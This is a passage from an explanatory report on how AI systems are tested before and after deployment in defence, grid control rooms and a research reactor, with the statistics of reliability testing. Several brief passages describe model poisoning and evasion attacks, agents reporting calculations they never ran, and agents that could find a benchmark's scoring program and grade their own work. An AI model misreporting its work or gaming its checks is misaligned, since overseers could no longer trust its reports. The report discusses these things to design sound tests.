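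The service's operational test agency, a government body responsible for independent operational tests, can then run an operational assessment. A trained unit uses a prototype under conditions as realistic as the stage allows, and the agency reports shortfalls and risks. An assessment can support a decision to field an early version for a particular use, but on the main purchasing routes it cannot replace the full operational test.

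Before the operational test, officials hold a readiness review. Under the Department of Defense instruction, they examine the earlier results, the remaining technical risks, the safety certifications and the entry criteria in the master plan. A drone whose crews still miss a quarter of the vehicles should not proceed to the operational test, which is expensive and would only confirm a known problem.

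### The operational test

The initial operational test uses drones that represent the ones the army will buy, with the intended software and manuals. Trained soldiers fly them under realistic combat conditions, against an opposing force that hides its vehicles and jams the radio. The test is end to end, so it would include the artillery unit that receives the drones' reports. The contractor's employees may take part only in the roles they would have in real operations. This rule matters for AI because an engineer who quietly restarts the model or adjusts a setting between flights can make the system look more dependable than it is.

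The operational test agency judges whether the system is effective, meaning that the unit can accomplish its mission with it, and suitable, meaning that the unit can use and maintain it in the field. The agency also considers whether the system survives attack. For AI, the Department of Defense manual extends live fire testing to include attacks on the model itself. Testers may attempt data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data used to train or test a model, and evasion, in which an enemy alters its own appearance or signals to fool the model. For example, an enemy might paint a pattern on a tank to make the model identify it as a lorry.

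The test plan has to specify when and how often developers train the models, including during the test. If they retrain the drone's model after the fourth of the nine flights in the grid, the results from the first four may not apply to the retrained model, and neither version will have been tested under every pair of conditions.

Once a test has started, the test lead must consult the agency's commander before changing an approved element, and must record and sign the change. For programmes on the oversight list, the director must also agree, but the test lead may go ahead if the director's representatives cannot be reached in time. If a crew's data are lost, the test remains incomplete unless the director waives the requirement for those data.

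The agency writes a report. For programmes on the oversight list, the director's staff also analyse the data separately, and the director reports to the defence secretary, to the official who decides on the purchase and to the defence committees of Congress. US law bars a major weapons programme from going beyond low-rate production until it has completed this test and the director has reported. The director can refuse to approve an inadequate test plan but cannot stop the official who decides on the purchase from accepting the risk and buying a system that did badly.

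Programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a shorter purchasing route for rapid prototyping and fielding, use an operational demonstration instead. Under the instruction, testers plan the demonstration as if it were an initial operational test when the system will go straight into service. A preliminary evaluation is enough if the programme will move to another route first.

### Monitoring in service

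Approval covers the drone and the enemy as they were during the test, but a year later the drone may have a new camera and the enemy better nets. The programme manager and the test organisations therefore decide in advance what will trigger new testing. Examples in the Department of Defense instruction include the passage of time and a substantial change in the operating environment or mission.

Testers also have to help detect data drift, a change between the inputs a model learned from and those it receives in use. Changes in the drone's accuracy are hard to measure in combat because nobody labels what the video actually shows. The share of boxes that operators dismiss roughly indicates how common false alarms are. A missed vehicle leaves no box to dismiss, so the army would also need people to review a sample of the video. Without that review, the drone could appear to be improving because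 it drew fewer false boxes every month, even as it missed more tanks.

When monitoring reveals a problem, the quickest response may be to switch the model off or go back to an earlier version. Under the manual, test organisations support both options, as well as automatic alerts. A follow-on operational test, with its own plan and report, can then measure the change and check whether a correction worked. The instruction calls for more dynamic follow-on testing of AI-enabled systems because they change more often.

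The rapid and urgent purchasing routes are exceptions to follow-on testing. A drone the army buys quickly for a war may therefore depend on the manager's monitoring when the enemy is adapting fastest. Stronger monitoring could make up for the missing test, but only if someone has the time and authority to act on what it finds.

A later upgrade might let the drone choose and attack a target without a further human decision. That would bring it under Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in January 2023 and still listed in the Department of War's *DoW Directives* in mid-2026. The directive generally requires senior officials to review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, so the army could not treat the change as a routine software update.

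### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence sets its main rules for AI in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024. It applies across the armed forces and the ministry. JSP 936 covers governance, development and assurance throughout a system's life, and implements the ministry's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability. Defence organisations appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and projects with greater ethical risks need higher-level approval.

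The US texts are organised around test events and the evidence for each purchase decision, while JSP 936 is organised more around risks and the people accountable for them. British contractors also work under Defence Standard 00-56, a general safety standard that requires an assurance case about safety, called a safety case. For the recognition drone, a British team would need much of the same evidence from test flights, but would present it as part of an argument that the risk is acceptable. A named person would be accountable for accepting that risk.

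The British approach makes it easier to trace who accepted a risk, and the American one makes it easier to see whether an independent body ran the test. Either can fail, for example if a British safety case rests on too few test flights or a buyer ignores an American report of thorough testing.

NATO's guidance is more general. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability. Its revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation that draws on existing test centres. Member states still approve their own weapons, but common test methods would help when, for example, a British unit receives target reports from an American drone, because each country could interpret the other's test results without repeating every test flight.

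### What the Air Force lacked in 2023

The 2023 National Academies study examined how the US Air Force was adapting its testing to AI. It found that the Air Force, despite decades of experience with aircraft, had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI-enabled systems. The study recommended that the Air Force name a senior officer or civilian executive to champion AI testing.

The department's written guidance has since filled much of the gap, though not for generative AI. The 2024 manual separates the developer's data from the testers' and requires AI expertise in the working group, while the 2025 guidebooks explain methods for test teams. Both the manual and the guidebooks apply to all the services, so an Air Force programme no longer has to invent its own process.

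Practice is harder to judge, since documents can require expertise that a programme doesn't have. Understaffing in central oversight is one warning sign. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Pentagon office that has overseen the military's responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). That office doesn't run the test flights, so its vacancies don't prove that testing is poor, but they leave fewer people to notice when a programme has skipped a stage.

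## How an energy programme is staged

The power sector has no counterpart to the Pentagon's AI manual and no single sequence of tests that an AI tool must pass before it enters a control room. Each company assembles its own sequence from methods engineers already use for relays and control software. Companies usually start by replaying past data through the tool, then move to simulation, hardware-in-the-loop testing and shadow mode before letting it advise a human operator. They may then give some tools limited automatic control.

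An energy programme is staged differently from a defence one partly because a grid is always in service. While an army can send a prototype drone to a range for a month, a grid company can't disconnect lines in a storm to see how its operators cope, so it depends more on simulation and on running the tool alongside the real control room.

### Rules and guidance for grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for high-voltage grids, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them in the United States. The standards cover areas such as operator certification, cyber security and regular checks on whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. A company must meet them whatever software it uses, even if the switching tool fails, so it has a strong reason to keep its written procedures usable. NERC also published a white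 paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but it is advisory, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in running the electricity supply. It is debatable whether a tool that only advises counts as a safety component. Developers of high-risk systems have duties on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, but the Act doesn't prescribe an order of tests.

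CIGRE, an international association of power engineers, set up a working group on AI in network operation in early 2022. In mid-2024, the group finished a technical brochure for grid operators on how AI could help with problems such as data overload and the mental load on staff.

Grid operators' own papers from 2024 and 2025 mostly describe early work or advisory uses. ISON's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems* (2024), from an international group of system operators, reports that research into AI decision support is being scoped. It also mentions assistants that answer staff questions about company policies and desk procedures, where a wrong answer is easier to catch. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) draws on trials at PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. It lists five needs that a company must meet to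 deploy and sustain AI, and warns that the technology's potential "will not be fully realized overnight". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, is more optimistic and predicts that decision-support systems will give operators real-time recommendations at critical moments. The switching tool would be such a system.

### Six stages for the switching tool

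The table shows one way to stage the switching tool. The pass marks are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own.

| Stage | Condition for entering | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | A fixed version of the tool, and records of line trips that the developer has never seen | The first recommendation clears the overload in at least 95% of the trips |
| Simulation | A network model that reproduces recent real trips | The tool clears at least 90% of overloads with two lines out |
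| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final software, installed on control-room computers | A recommendation appears within 30 seconds, even during a flood of alarms, and a warning appears whenever data are missing |
| Shadow mode | A live data feed that cannot carry commands back to the grid | The company has recorded at least 30 real overloads and can explain every bad recommendation |
| Advice to an operator | Trained operators who have recently rehearsed the written procedures | Operators clear overloads within ten minutes more often than they do with the procedures alone |
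| Limited automatic control | A short list of reversible actions, an independent check and an off switch | None: the company regularly decides whether to extend, keep or withdraw the permission |

### Replay and simulation

Suppose the company has records of 600 line trips over eight years, each of which overloaded another line. The test team feeds the tool only the readings that the control room had at the time, because engineers often correct such records afterwards, and a tool tested on corrected data will look better than it is. The team also withholds the records of whole storms from the developer, since two trips an hour apart in the same storm are almost the same case.

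The operator's past action is a poor standard for judging the tool. Suppose the tool agrees with the operator in 420 of 600 trips, and the operator's action worked in all 420. In the other 180, nobody took the tool's action, so the records don't include its outcome. The team runs a power-flow calculation for each one and finds that the tool's action would have cleared the overload in 162. The tool agreed with the operators in 70% of trips but was right in 97% (582/600), so it passes.

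As in the earlier example, though, a second line was already out in only 24 of the 600 trips (4%). The tool could get 15 of those 24 wrong and still pass. The company needs many more hard cases than its own history contains, and a simulator can supply them. A network with 200 lines has 19,900 pairs. At half a second each, a computer can simulate every pair in under three hours. If the tool again clears only 37.5% of the overloads with two lines out, it fails this stage by a wide margin.

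A simulator also lets testers see what happens after the first recommendation, because the tool's action changes the simulated grid and the tool then has to respond to the result. In a replay, the recorded grid behaviour stays the same whatever the tool recommends. Testers using a simulator might find that the tool opens a breaker to relieve one line, then recommends closing it two minutes later because another line has become overloaded, even though each recommendation might look sensible in isolation.

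After the failure, the developer retrains the model on more cases with two lines out. The retrained model is a new test article, so it goes back to replay. Repeating the tests takes little effort because a computer can run both stages overnight.

### Real equipment and live data

In the hardware-in-the-loop stage, the company connects its control-room computers, and perhaps a few real relays, to a real-time simulator. Replay and simulation usually give the tool all its readings together, but real readings arrive at different times. Suppose breaker positions arrive immediately and line loadings arrive every four seconds. Just after a trip, the tool may combine the new breaker positions with the old loadings and recommend relief for the wrong line. Having the tool wait for the next full set of readings could be enough to fix this. The team can also cut or corrupt data feeds without endangering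 customers.

In shadow mode, the tool runs on live data, but operators don't see its recommendations and it can't send commands. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) uses a related term, "digital shadow", for a virtual copy of a plant that receives data automatically and sends nothing back. Nuclear plants that are isolated against cyberattack typically use this one-way data flow.

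Purdue University used a similar arrangement for a conventional upgrade when it replaced the controls of its research reactor. According to *Digital Control System Purdue University*, a supplier's account, engineers installed the new hardware and software alongside the old controls and compared the two. This was easier than it would be for the switching tool, because two control systems reading the same detector should agree, whereas the tool and an operator may choose different actions that both work.

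Shadow mode collects the most important cases slowly. The company had 600 overloads in eight years, or 75 a year, so recording 30 would take about five months, and only one or two of those would have a second line out. A count of overloads would be a better exit condition than a calendar deadline, because three calm months might produce very few. Shadow mode is better suited to finding everyday faults, such as an outdated network map.

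### Advice and automatic control

Once operators can see the recommendations, the tool can affect the grid. The company might begin at one desk, with a second operator who works from the written procedures without seeing the tool's screen. If both operators choose the same action, the tool has done no harm. If they choose differently, they have a reason to stop and check, if there is time. The company also records every recommendation an operator rejects and the reason. A run of rejections at one substation may mean the model is wrong there or the operators know something missing from its data.

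Many companies could reasonably stay at this stage permanently. An operator may take a minute or two to read a recommendation and act on it, which is fast enough when the overload must be cleared within ten. Automatic control makes more sense when people are too slow or the task is frequent and dull.

If the company goes further, it should start with actions that are easy to reverse. It might let the tool reclose one breaker at one substation, at most once an hour, and only if a power-flow calculation shows that every nearby line would stay below 90% of its rating. Protective relays would still work independently of the model, so a bad command could trip a line but shouldn't destroy a transformer. The company would need new evidence before adding a second breaker, because their effects may interact.

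### Assistants built on language models

The switching tool does one narrow job, but laboratories are also trying to put language models, the technology behind chatbots, into control rooms. The US Department of Energy's renewable energy laboratory, NREL (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies, or NLR), has a research project called eGridGPT. NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from December, discusses generative AI alongside the habits of organisations that rarely have accidents, including a reluctance to simplify and deference to people with expertise. Those habits are useful design aims, but a utility deciding whether to use such an assistant would still need to know how often its advice is wrong. Finding out takes the same stages as for the switching tool.

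Language models are harder to stage because they can do many different tasks. The switching tool always produces a ranked list, and testers can check each entry with a power-flow calculation. A language model might explain a procedure, summarise alarms, or run as an agentic system, which pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions and tools. Testers have to check an agentic system's steps as well as its answer, because it can write a convincing report about a calculation it never ran.

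### Separating claims from evidence

*PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that gives an agent a model of a grid and a set of tools. The agent must find which pairs of lines or transformers would do the most damage if lost at once. The test network is a standard one with 39 connection points, and the benchmark covers 46 of its lines and transformers, which form 1,035 pairs (46 × 45/2). The agent may run a power-flow check on only 80 of the pairs before submitting the 20 it considers worst. A hidden program has already worked through all 1,035.

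The benchmark counts how many of the true worst 20 pairs the agent found, in three ways. The claims score counts those the agent submitted, whether or not it checked them. The evidence score counts only those it both submitted and checked, according to the log. The third score counts all those it checked, including any it left out of its report. An agent that submits twelve of the worst 20 but has checked only five of those twelve scores 60% on claims and 25% on evidence.

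Mylonas and colleagues tested four language models, along with simple scripts, on eight variants of the network with different demand and generation. The figures below are averages:

| Agent | Pairs checked (of 80 allowed) | Worst 20: checked | Worst 20: checked and submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that picks pairs of heavily loaded branches | 80 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
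| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random choice | 80 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Command-R | 19 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 28 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Command-R's results show why the separate scores are useful. It found more of the dangerous pairs than Qwen3.5 did, with a quarter of the checks. But it formally submitted a report in only one of the eight variants, so an engineer would usually have received nothing.

Qwen3.5, by contrast, used its whole budget and backed every claim with a check, yet it did no better than random choice. It had followed one of the benchmark's ranking tools, which was a poor guide on this network. Evidence that an agent checked its claims is therefore necessary, but it does little to show whether the agent looked in the right places.

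The best language model also did worse than a simple script that any engineer could write. GPT-5.5's results varied widely between variants, with a standard deviation of about four pairs out of 20. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the ranking is dated, but the scoring method is still current. None of the language models changed the generators' output to reduce the danger, although the tools allowed it. A script that did so cut the severity of the worst 20 cases by about 8%.

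### What the benchmarks leave out

The pilot uses a simplified power-flow calculation that ignores voltage, so the benchmark would count an agent's action as a success if it cleared every overload but made the voltage collapse. Mylonas and colleagues also leave out limits on reactive power (the part of the flow that supports voltage), transformer settings, and emergency ratings that depend on which equipment has failed. They say the pilot cannot replace a full security analysis.

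*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) is broader and comes closer to the switching tool's job. It has 41 families of task, including switching operations to correct problems after a line is lost. A program recalculates the physical result of each answer and ignores the agent's explanation, so a fluent argument for a bad relay setting earns no credit. A generator with a private seed produces fresh test cases, which keeps them out of training data. Each agent works in a sealed environment because it might otherwise find the scoring program among the files and use it to mark its own work.

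The strongest agents scored close to the maximum. They may be ready for harder engineering work, or the tasks may be too easy to separate good agents from very good ones. Trashchenkov's scoring programs are compact calculations, and none runs a full grid simulator. Some of the tasks had faults. When every agent failed the same task, Trashchenkov treated the failure as a possible defect in the test, and this exposed a bug in a scoring program that earlier checks had missed. Utilities could copy this practice, because a tool may fail a replay due to an error in the answer key.

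Both benchmarks belong before replay in the switching tool's sequence. They cost little to run and can help a company decide which model to try, but a high score does not justify skipping a stage.

### The Purdue reactor test

Purdue University's reactor, PUR-1, has gone further than these benchmarks, to a trial of automatic control on real equipment. It dates from 1962 and is tiny. According to POWER Magazine's *Fully Digital Nuclear I&C Upgrade Gets ‘Unprecedented’ NRC License*, it is rated at 12 kilowatts of heat and runs at 1 kilowatt. A large power reactor produces about 3 million kilowatts of heat, or 250,000 times PUR-1's rating.

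Researchers from Idaho National Laboratory, Purdue and the University of Illinois adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, more than 1,000 miles away. Idaho National Laboratory announced the result on July 13 in *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026). *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026), dated September 23, appears to describe the same test.

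The team controlled one auxiliary control rod, aiming to smooth out small fluctuations in the reactor's power. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing one further into the core slows the chain reaction and pulling it out speeds it up. Computers in Idaho calculated the rod's movements using a digital twin, a virtual copy of the reactor that stays synchronised with the real one, and nobody at the reactor moved the rod by hand. A Microsoft cloud service in Virginia linked the sites.

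The researchers used AI only in the later half of the work. They first closed the loop with an automatic adjustment system, then made it more autonomous with a reinforcement learning model running in software that simulates the reactor's physics. Nuclear News' *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor* (2026) gives the same order of events. Starting with the conventional version was sensible because a fault in the long-distance link would show up before anyone could mistake it for a fault in the model.

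The main limit on the experiment was that the reactor's own safety systems kept full control throughout and could override the remote commands. Idaho National Laboratory gives no figures for how far or fast the rod could move, how many runs there were, how long they lasted or how closely the power stayed on target. It also doesn't compare the learned model with the conventional loop, so readers can't tell whether AI improved the control. It's unclear, too, what would have happened to the rod if the cloud link had failed. The result is good evidence that the connection can work. To count as a demonstration in the stricter sense used for the switching tool, it would also need published pass criteria and results against them.

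A paper by Theos and colleagues, from the team that built the digital twin, describes two-way communication with the reactor, but in that design commands return to a separate testbed, which keeps the reactor's own controls isolated. The laboratory, however, says that its instructions moved the auxiliary rod. The July test may have used a different route from the one in the paper, and a published diagram of the actual route would show whether it did.

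### What permission the test had

Permission for the digital controls came well before the AI. Purdue University's *Submission of License Amendment Request, PUR-1, Docket 50-182* (2017) asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to allow digital control and instrumentation at its PUR-1 reactor. The NRC granted the licence on April 1, 2019, about seven years after the upgrade project began. Purdue University's *At the nation's only all-digital nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments* (2026) says that no other all-digital reactor has an NRC licence.

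Idaho National Laboratory says only that the approach used in the remote test aligns with the commission's requirements because it works alongside the safety controls rather than replacing them. It doesn't mention a separate approval for remote or AI control. US rules allow a licensed operator to run some tests without a licence amendment if the tests stay within the existing safety analysis, and a small adjustment to a low-power reactor might well qualify. The announcement doesn't say whether Purdue relied on that rule.

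The project also took several years to reach a closed loop. Purdue's researchers finished their digital twin in 2023 and used it to try out algorithms without affecting the reactor. One algorithm predicted changes in a measure of how steadily the reactor produces power, with 99% accuracy. Secure communications followed in 2025 and remote control in 2026. The stages came in a similar order to the switching tool's: new controls beside the old ones, then one-way use of live data, then a narrow form of automatic control.

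The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has much larger ambitions than this test, aiming to use AI to speed up the design, licensing, construction and operation of nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory presents the Purdue work as an advance towards that goal, although a programme for the laboratory's own research funded it. The test did move a rod at Purdue, but faster licensing and construction are still aims.

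### How nuclear regulators grade AI

In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outlined four levels of autonomy above the use of no AI. At the lowest level, insight, a machine assists a person who decides. At the second, collaboration, the machine plays a larger part in the person's decision. At the third, operation, the machine decides and a person supervises. At the fourth, full autonomy, the machine decides without human intervention. A nuclear version of the switching tool would fall into one of the two lowest levels. The learned control loop at Purdue was closest to operation.

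Autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk. A model that files maintenance reports without supervision is highly autonomous, but its mistakes may do little more than waste an engineer's time. A model that advises whether an emergency cooling pump is fit for service has very little autonomy, but a wrong answer could remove a protection that the plant needs in an accident. In 2024 the British, Canadian and American nuclear regulators published joint advice on AI that considers the consequences of failure together with the degree of autonomy. Operators should expect to provide stronger evidence as autonomy and the consequences of failure increase.

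Judging the consequences is the more familiar task, because nuclear plants already classify equipment by its importance to safety. In British practice, safety functions are sorted into categories from A to C, with A the most important. An AI component can start in the same category as the function it supports. The developer can then reduce what depends on the model, for example by adding a simple independent system that shuts the reactor down whatever the model does. The Purdue team had such protection, which is largely why it could let a learned model move a rod.

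Autonomy is harder to judge from a design document. If operators accept the pump model's advice 99 times out of 100 without checking, the model has nearly as much influence as one that makes the decisions itself. A regulator that grades it by its official role would ask for too little evidence. Records from the advice stage would help, since they show how often operators disagree with the model and whether they catch its mistakes.

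The Purdue result doesn't carry over directly to a large power reactor, where the consequences of failure would be far greater and the physics is different. At 1 kilowatt the fuel barely warms up, but in a power reactor temperature changes alter the chain reaction that the model is meant to control. A developer would have to repeat the stages for the larger plant, starting with data and a simulator specific to that plant.

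Some evidence from smaller projects may still be reusable. On October 22, 2026, the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants for commercial reactors use analyses and test data from demonstrations under the energy and defence departments, according to *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data* (Patel, 2026). The rule concerns reactors in general, but if a demonstration reactor used AI controls, the applicant would need to show that the commercial plant would use the same version of the model under similar conditions.

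## How many trials a claim needs

A pass mark such as 95% means little until the company also decides how many trials to run. In a test of 20 trials, a switching tool that is right only 90% of the time has about a 39% chance of getting at least 19 right and passing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that average benchmark accuracy doesn't establish reliability either.

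Suppose the developer has retrained the switching tool. The company wants to know how often the tool's first recommendation would be harmful, meaning it would push another line over its rating. The company will accept a harmful recommendation in fewer than 1% of overloads. At 75 overloads a year, that is fewer than three every four years.

The company counts failures per overload because the tool acts only when an overload occurs. The drone's navigation model works continuously, so failures per flight hour would be a better measure for it. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) warns that the two kinds of measure are not interchangeable. A claim also has to give the failure rate and the strength of the evidence for it.

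### The zero-failure formula

If a tool fails with probability p on each independent trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. For a tool that fails 1% of the time, that chance is 90% for ten trials, 37% for 100 and just under 5% for 299. A tool that fails more often is even less likely to complete 299 trials without a failure. After 299 clean trials, the team can therefore reject a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence.

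For any confidence level C, the team needs enough trials to make (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95% confidence, the number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra trials, but each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes ten times as many.

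In classical statistics, "95% confidence" means that software worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*). It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this particular tool is good.

A result also applies only to cases like those in the sample. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that turned written requirements into valid engineering models in all 604 test cases. This puts the failure rate below about 0.5% at 95% confidence, but only for similar prompts given to the same mixture of four language models.

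### Allowing a failure and stopping early

A zero-failure test rejects many good tools. A tool that fails 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the company's 1% limit, still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If the company allows one failure, it needs 473 trials to support the same claim, but the tool's chance of passing rises from about 74% to 92%. Allowing two failures takes 628 trials.

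The company has to choose one of these plans before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 trials, sees one failure and then decides to continue to 473. A tool with a 1% failure rate now has two chances to pass, which raises its overall chance of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

A sequential test lets the team look at the results as they arrive without adding to this risk. In the standard version, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, the team chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, here 0.1% and 1%. After each trial, it calculates how probable the results so far would be under each rate. It stops when one rate makes them 19 times as probable as the other. This keeps the risk of accepting a system with the unacceptable rate at about 5%, and likewise the risk of rejecting one with the acceptable rate.

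Under this rule, the team accepts the tool after 326 trials without a failure. If there is one failure, the team has to continue to trial 581, and if there are two within the first 185 trials, it rejects the tool. A tool that fails 5% of the time would be rejected after about 40 trials on average. Compared with the fixed plan of 473 trials, the sequential test needs 147 fewer if there are no failures and 108 more if there is one. The test assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so if the developer retrains the tool after a failure, the count starts again.

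### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Aircraft certification aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a similar level of reliability. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which works out to about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years.

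Correcting faults during the test doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining faults are rare. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on six programs and found that exposing the last fault they needed to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

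Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that, after a test with no failures, someone with no prior opinion should give the system an even chance of running for as long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, but provide very little evidence about the next million.

Engineers can multiply small failure probabilities instead of testing for joint failures only if the failures are independent, and testing may not show whether they are. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail independently, both should fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But Butler and Finelli show that if the programs failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. In the switching tool, the model and the power-flow check that screens its recommendations use the same measurements,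 so the company can't simply multiply their failure rates.

The main exception is a system that acts rarely but that testers can run quickly, such as the switching tool. At half a second per simulated overload, 3 million clean runs would take about 17 days and could support a claim of at most one harmful recommendation per million overloads. With real operators and 15 minutes per run, the same number of runs would take about 85 years.

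In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that cheaper computing has made much longer tests feasible, but add that the main uncertainty may then be whether the test equipment and the program that marks the answers are trustworthy. For the switching tool, errors in the fast simulator matter as well. A claim of one in a million would be unconvincing if there were a 1% chance that the marking program missed a whole class of harmful actions.

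What testers can show depends on the system, the budget and the other evidence available. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that they set a fixed numerical limit. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence laboratory, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The guidance in international standards is similarly mixed. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, a general safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for its strictest safety level but states that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

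Under British nuclear guidance that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant with a stricter overall target needed separate protection. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim of one in 10,000. By 2011, however, the protection system of a proposed British reactor had a target of one failure in a billion demands, which would take 3 billion such trials.

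### When trials are not independent

Test teams often get large numbers of trials by varying a smaller set of scenarios. Suppose the company builds 100 storms in its simulator and runs each one 30 times with slightly different demand and weather. The 3,000 runs could be enough to rule out a 0.1% failure rate if they were independent. But if the tool handles one version of a storm well, it will probably handle the other 29 well too, so each further run of that storm adds less information.

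Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With 30 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8, so the 3,000 runs provide about as much evidence as 441 independent ones. If none of them fails, the company can rule out failure rates above about 0.7%, which is seven times the limit it thought it had shown.

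| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 3,000 | 441 |
| 100 | 300 | 30,000 | 493 |
| 200 | 15 | 3,000 | 789 |

Testing on twice as many storms nearly doubles the evidence, even with the same total number of runs, while testing on ten times as many variations of the same storms adds almost none.

The correction is approximate, and it depends on the correlation between runs of the same storm, which the team can't estimate from the results if every run succeeds. The team has to estimate it from earlier versions that did fail, or assume the worst case, a correlation of one. Each storm then counts as a single trial, and 100 storms without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 3%. Agentic systems complicate this further because they may act differently each time they run the same scenario.

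### Choosing the test points

A team can also use trials to find which conditions cause trouble, but this requires a different plan. In a designed experiment, the team changes several conditions together in a balanced pattern. It might test the switching tool with one or two lines out, normal or extreme demand, and complete or missing data, which makes eight combinations. With 40 runs of each, the team can compare 160 runs with missing data against 160 without. It can use the same 320 runs to compare the two levels of demand.

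If the team instead started from normal conditions and changed one thing at a time, it would split the 320 runs between four situations and could compare only 80 runs with 80 others. It would also miss any failure that occurs only when two lines are out during extreme demand.

A team short of time can run a carefully chosen half of the eight combinations. With the usual half, the team cannot separate the effect of missing data from the joint effect of lines out and demand, so it has to assume that one of them is small. That assumption is often reasonable for machinery but riskier for a learned model, whose behaviour can change abruptly between neighbouring conditions.

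Combinatorial testing, the method used to choose the drone's nine flights, saves even more tests when there are many conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests include every pair of settings and twelve include every set of three. The method assumes that a few conditions together cause a failure, and that they cause it every time. If two conditions together make the tool fail only one time in 20, a single run with both will miss the problem 95% of the time.

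Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that combinatorial test sets are not valid for judging AI unless testers also know how common each situation is in use. The objection is correct for failure rates but weaker when the aim is to find faults, because a fault is worth correcting however the team found it. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a counterexample proves that failure is possible but doesn't show whether the failure rate meets a required limit.

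### Matching the trials to expected use

Wiesbrock, who works for a Berlin software-testing company, shows how two competent testers can measure different accuracies for the same product. An image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a German customer would see 90.7%. Both testers could have reached that figure by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by each animal's actual share.

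The company can use the same correction to study rare cases closely without distorting the overall rate. In its records, a second line was already out in 4% of overloads. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 40 of these, so the team deliberately runs 500 of each kind:

| | Share of real overloads | Runs | Harmful recommendations | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line out | 96% | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
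| Two lines out | 4% | 500 | 30 | 6% |

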